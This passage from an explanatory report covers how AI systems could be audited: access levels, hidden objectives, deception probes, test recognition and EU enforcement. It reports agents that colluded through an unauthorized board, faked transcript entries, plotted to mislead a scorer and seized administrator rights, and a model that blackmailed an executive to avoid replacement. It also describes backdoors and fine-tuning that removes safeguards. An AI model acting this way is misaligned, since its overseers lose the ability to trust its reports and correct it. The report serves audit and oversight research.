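An overseer could also test auditors by planting faults. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman in which whoever pays for the monitoring secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. For AI, an engineer might disable one alert in a contained test system without telling the auditor. An auditor who only confirms that the company has a monitoring policy would miss the disabled alert.

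A low audit fee is another warning sign, and regulators can check it much more easily. In Gujarat, an audit often cost less than taking the measurements it was supposed to contain. If AI auditors had to report their fees and hours worked, an official could spot fees too low to cover the work without knowing anything about the model.

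## What an auditor must be able to see

Even an independent auditor will miss a lot if they can only question the model. How much access they need depends on the claim they are checking. Anyone with an account can test whether a chatbot refuses to explain how to make nerve gas, but questioning the chatbot can't establish whether the company tested it before letting employees use it.

### Three kinds of access

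Black-box access lets an auditor only send a model inputs and see its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect and run the model's internals, including its weights and its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer), and can fine-tune the model by training it a little further on chosen examples. Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, such as training records, logs, internal test results, documents and staff.

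*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of outside-the-box access. It also describes grey-box access, in which the auditor sees a few internal quantities, such as the probability the model gave each possible next word.

White-box access is no substitute for documents. A model's weights hold no record of when a test took place or who read the result.

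| Claim | Black-box access | White-box access | Outside-the-box access |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The model refuses dangerous requests" | Can prove it false, and estimate how often the model fails on the requests tried | Can find failures that ordinary questioning misses | Shows which failures the developer already knew about |
| "The model has no hidden objective" | Can catch a model that gives itself away, but a clean result may mean little | Can give evidence either way, but not yet proof | Can show whether training might have taught it one |
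| "We tested the model before internal use" | Cannot check | Cannot check | Test logs and usage logs show which came first |
| "We followed our framework" | Can repeat a promised test, but not show what the company did | Can repeat more kinds of test, with the same limit | Records and interviews show what staff tested and decided |

Illinois's audits will check whether developers follow their own frameworks, so auditors will need documents and interviews more than model weights. Records can mislead, especially if staff prepared them for the auditor. Taking logs directly from the company's systems and asking the engineers who ran a test what happened is safer than relying on a summary.

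### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that a model accepts far too many inputs for anyone to try them all. Suppose someone has planted a backdoor that makes the model drop its safeguards when its input contains a particular sequence of five words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, so an auditor who tried a million a second would need about three million years to try them all.

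A black-box auditor also can't tell which part of a system produced a response. A chatbot's refusal may come from the model or from a filter that screens what users type. The difference matters if someone steals the weights, because the thief gets the model without the filter. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

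White-box access lets an auditor search for attacks with less guesswork. The auditor can compute a gradient, which shows how small changes to an input would push the model toward a forbidden answer, and use it to find a successful attack. This is harder with text than with images because a word can't change by a tiny amount, but workable methods exist. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as white-box attacks on open models and then also worked on the closed ones.

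Developers train models to refuse dangerous questions, but the knowledge often stays in the weights, and fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo most of the safety training. An auditor who fine-tunes a model this way learns what someone who stole the weights could get out of it.

The number of possible inputs also limits white-box attacks, which find more failures but can't certify that none are left. Casper and colleagues think interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, can go further. For example, a model may flatter users by echoing their politics. If a classifier can't tell from the model's internals whether a user has said they are conservative or liberal, the model has little to base its flattery on. That is better evidence than a thousand conversations without flattery, though a better classifier might find what the first one missed.

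*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least black-box access. Such access works on any kind of model and lets the auditor examine the actual system, whereas documents may describe only the system the company meant to build. This is consistent with Casper and colleagues' argument, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. But the paper also claims that black-box results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice. That claim is too strong because it assumes the system cannot tell a test from real use.

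### Claims that something is absent

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that recent AI laws call for evidence that a model lacks certain properties, such as a hidden objective, while outside evaluators mostly supply tests of behavior. A model that hides its objective during a test leaves the same record as a model that never had one, so evaluators cannot use the test to tell them apart, however carefully they run it.

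They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support it. A fragile claim may be true, but officials and customers give it more weight than it deserves.

Passing a behavioral test is no evidence against a hidden objective if the model can conceal it perfectly. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden objective. If such a model would always pass the test, a pass leaves the chance at 10 percent, and so do a hundred passes. If it would pass only half the time, one pass lowers the chance to about 5 percent, and passing five independent tests lowers it to about 0.3 percent. Behavioral tests therefore provide some evidence as long as concealment is imperfect, and the disagreement is over how well models can conceal their objectives.

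The claim about what laws demand is weaker. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a framework and follow it, but not to prove that a model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu would reply that they are measuring what it would take to check a company's safety claims independently, not what satisfies the statute. They also admit that their ratings mix description with judgment, and that they checked only four of their 21 laws and other instruments against the original text. Their argument fits the EU better, because the AI Act requires the largest developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control.

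They still see some use for behavioral tests. An auditor who wants to know whether a model can find software vulnerabilities can ask it to find some, and success shows that it can. Measuring bias works much the same way. Failure to find any vulnerabilities is harder to interpret, because the model may be holding back.

### What internal inspection can deliver today

The simplest tool for looking inside a model is a linear probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations and estimates whether, for example, the model is being deceptive. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested such probes in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) on Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses when set to wrongly flag 1 percent of ordinary ones.

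That result is impressive, but not good enough to base an inspection on. If 1 response in 1,000 is deceptive, then 100,000 responses include 100 deceptive ones, and the probe catches at least 95 of them. It also flags about 1,000 honest responses, so only about 9 percent of the responses it flags are deceptive. Somebody would have to investigate the rest. The researchers did not think the probes were a robust defense yet.

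Anthropic ran a more realistic trial in 2025. One group of researchers trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting known flaws in the system that graded its answers. Four other teams then tried to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed.

The result supports wider access, but not interpretability in particular, since the three successful teams also searched the training data and questioned the model. The team that failed lacked both weights and data, so the trial doesn't show which it needed more. Anthropic had planted the objective, and one that arose by accident might leave fewer traces in the data.

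Progress elsewhere has been mixed. Seth and Sankarapu report that sparse autoencoders, a popular method for breaking a model's activations into recognizable concepts, have done worse than simple probes on practical tasks. They also report that Google DeepMind has shifted from reverse-engineering whole models to more modest and practical goals.

They propose a voluntary pilot in which a developer supports a specific claim, such as that a model refuses to help make biological weapons, with three kinds of internal evidence. The evidence would come from a probe, from activation patching (altering parts of the model's internal state to see which ones produce the refusal), and from a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent verifier would repeat all three analyses inside sealed hardware and publish the results, including any failures.

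They consider this at least partly feasible now for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. For models above about 405 billion, they call full patching and the comparison with the earlier model "aspirational". Developers seldom publish the size of their best models, but many are probably too large for the full pilot. A developer could also train a model to score well on the probe, which is one reason to look for agreement among three kinds of evidence.

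### Volkswagen's diesel engines

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product that behaved differently during testing than on the road. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emit on American roads. The engineers put portable instruments in three cars and drove them through cities, up hills and along highways. One car went from Los Angeles to Seattle and back.

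Both Volkswagens in the study had met the legal limits in the laboratory. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which made it harder to blame the instruments.

After the results came out in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. California's air regulator tested the updated cars and found that they still polluted too much. Regulators then refused to approve Volkswagen's diesels for the next model year, and in September 2015 the company admitted that it had used software to cheat. The software detected a laboratory test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is running on rollers. It then turned the pollution controls fully on.

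The engineers who exposed the problem never saw the software, although people often cite this case as an argument for inspecting a system's internals. They ran a black-box test in conditions that the car did not detect as a test. After the cheating was widely known, other researchers examined the engine software and found the cheating code in hundreds of versions of it, which explained how the trick worked.

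The road test worked because anyone can rent a car and exhaust is easy to measure. The public has no such access to a model that a company uses only internally. The nearest equivalent to a road test is the developer's log of what the model did in real use, which an auditor can read only with outside-the-box access. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the cheating code deliberately, so there were people and documents for investigators to find, but a model might learn to behave well during tests without anybody at the company intending it.

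### Models that recognize tests

Models can often tell when someone is testing them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models a mix of transcripts from tests and real use and asked which were which. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time. Random guessing would score 50 percent, and the human comparison group scored 92. Much more capable models have come out since.

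There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognize a test. In a 2025 study cited by Seth and Sankarapu, Aengus Lynch and colleagues put models in fictional companies where they could avoid being replaced by blackmailing an executive. In one version, Claude Opus 4 first considered whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs in which it concluded the situation was real, and in about 7 percent of those in which it concluded it was being tested. The researchers did not assign those beliefs at random, so something else about a run might explain both the belief and the blackmail.

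Anthropic came closer to a causal test with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose outputs often included suspicions that it was being evaluated. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to those suspicions, the model misbehaved somewhat more in some tests. This experiment requires white-box access, which is a good reason to give outside auditors the same access.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face provides newer evidence. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents knew an automated scorer would grade their hacking exercises and had looked up the paper describing the benchmark. They wrongly concluded that the scorer would also read their transcripts, so they worked on ways to falsify them. The agents needed little insight to recognize the test, because their instructions had told them how they would pass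 or fail. But they also planned how to mislead the scorer, and such planning makes a good test result hard to trust.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Because access varies so much, the public learns very little from the word "audited" alone. Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on what the auditor could see and what they had to take on trust.

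AAL-1 describes the best audits done today. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The group recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI. AAL-2 requires the auditor to see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally and makes safety decisions. The group recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

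AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, technically or organizationally. At the top level, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. The auditor would have to know that the records are accurate and that the company has not withheld others, which is more assurance than any financial audit offers.

The grade would help readers most when an audit finds no problems. At AAL-1, "no evidence of dangerous behavior" may mean only that the company's own data contained none. Brundage and colleagues also propose that each report list its assumptions and expire when one of them stops being true, for example when the developer changes the model.

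### METR's investigation at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research had better access than most outside evaluators when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI gave their three investigators about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had done, including their unedited reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. The investigators also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

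The investigators could not query the model behind about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, so they asked for data and worked with what OpenAI's staff extracted. Their agreement limited them to seven questions about the period from June 26 to July 13. It excluded how the behavior had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards and repairs were adequate, and how agents later took over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

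According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR said shortly before visiting OpenAI that a thorough investigation would need to include running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar incidents. During the visit, METR interviewed staff and received most of the transcripts.

METR found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared store of software packages. About 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the benchmark's target programs could not be exploited in the intended way, which gave many agents a reason to look for ways to cheat.

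The agents also learned to fake entries in their own transcripts, so that they seemed to have run one command when they had run another. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained such fakes, which were all small experiments and easy to spot. This is a problem for anyone who relies on transcripts, but it also suggests that the agents' concealment is still far from perfect.

The investigators' findings improved as their access did. For their first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search can miss agents that used the board for something else. On the third visit, they received 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any use of the board. They learned only then that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was an agent's name.

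They also checked whether their data was complete. They drew 100 messages at random, looked for the agent that had written each one, and estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. Other auditors could repeat this check with little effort, and a company that had withheld a large share of its records would probably fail it.

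The investigators had to take some things on trust. OpenAI said the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign otherwise. By July 19, a day before OpenAI copied the board's contents, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that hosted it. They could have altered the record before it was copied, though METR thinks this is unlikely. The AI agents that helped with the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 percent of the agents under investigation, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators.

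The report does not include an assurance level. It probably belongs at AAL-1 on the scale of Brundage and colleagues, with some of the access of AAL-2 but a much narrower scope. It is good evidence of what the agents did in one week of July, but it can't support a claim that OpenAI has since fixed the problem, because the investigators did not examine that.

### The EU's powers to demand and to test

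The European Commission can demand much of what METR had to negotiate. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it require documents and any other information it needs to check a provider's compliance. If that information isn't enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It may appoint outside experts for these evaluations and can fine a provider that refuses access. Regulators can also interview employees during investigations, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*.

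Article 92 mentions access through an API, the interface that software uses to query a model, and through other technical means "including source code". But a model's behavior comes mostly from its weights, not its source code. The Commission could argue that "other technical means" include inspecting the weights on the developer's premises, though no court has yet ruled on this.

The AI Office began by requesting documents. One set of its August requests covered security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models on the market, according to Mondaq. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The three subjects in the first set all require outside-the-box evidence, which suits a regulator that wants to know what companies actually do.

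The Commission judged OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures about their summer incidents insufficient and demanded more, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Its November questions also covered which models had caused the incidents and how the companies had changed their practices, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the companies' replies arrived on November 24. The Commission has not publicly called any answer to a formal request insufficient, although Henna Virkkunen came close when she said she still lacked the overall picture.

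Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Its unnamed sources said the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

The EU has found it harder to test models than to send questions. In May 2026, before the EU's powers took effect, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had not led to access to Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos. The American export controls then delayed the EU for months, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again,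 according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. A legal right to test a model is of limited use if another government can stop the developer from granting access.

etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on developers' statements. It could then choose tests the developer has not seen. But it could not reproduce how a company uses a model internally, so it would still need the logs.

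### Stolen weights, trade secrets and cost

Developers have good reason to worry about who sees their weights. A thief who copies them gets a product that may have cost billions of dollars to develop, and can then remove its safeguards. A regulator's test center would be another target for spies. The Decoder reported that when journalists asked in May how the Commission would protect a model, its spokesperson gave no specifics.

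The safest way to let auditors examine a model's weights is to have them work where the weights are already stored. Casper and colleagues suggest a secure room at the developer's site, and point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear facilities in person. METR and Redwood worked on OpenAI's premises, so the practical difficulties are manageable. Auditors could also build their tests on a mock model and send them to the company to run on the real one.

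Remote access is more convenient but harder to secure. An auditor might work through an interface that runs any internal test they ask for without letting them copy the weights. But some test results reveal the weights. If part of a model multiplies its 10,000 inputs by a table of weights, and the auditor can see both the inputs and the products, 10,000 well-chosen examples are enough to calculate the whole table. Casper and colleagues would let developers object to a particular request and have somebody adjudicate the dispute. Ideally, that person would not work for the developer.

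They also observe that a company's own employees may leak more than auditors would, because rivals keep trying to hire them. The comparison is fair, but any risk from auditors comes on top of the risk from employees. Confidentiality contracts, background checks and penalties for leaks can keep the added risk small.

Disclosure should be staged to protect trade secrets. Auditors see everything they need on site, the regulator and the company's board get the full report, and the public gets a version without the sensitive details. The public version should also leave out some findings that could be misused. Seth and Sankarapu point out that the methods that show which parts of a model make it refuse a request could also help someone disable those parts. Security researchers already do something similar when they give a software company time, often 90 days, to fix a flaw before they publish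 it.

Staging can also hide bad news. A public statement about what the redactions left out, like METR's, reveals no company secrets, and an auditor's refusal to sign one would itself be a warning.

Cost is the weakest of the three objections for companies of this size. METR estimates that its investigation used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. A company with $70 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about three minutes. Senior engineers' time is probably the greater expense, particularly in the weeks after an accident.

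An auditor can also save the deepest inspection for when it is needed. Suppose a basic audit with documents and black-box tests costs $200,000, and an on-site inspection of the model's internals costs another $3 million. If one basic audit in ten justifies the inspection, the average cost is $500,000 instead of $3.2 million. But a model that conceals well would pass the basic audit and never be inspected on site. Inspecting a random tenth of the models that pass would raise the average to about $770,000, and no developer could then count on a clean basic audit to avoid inspection.
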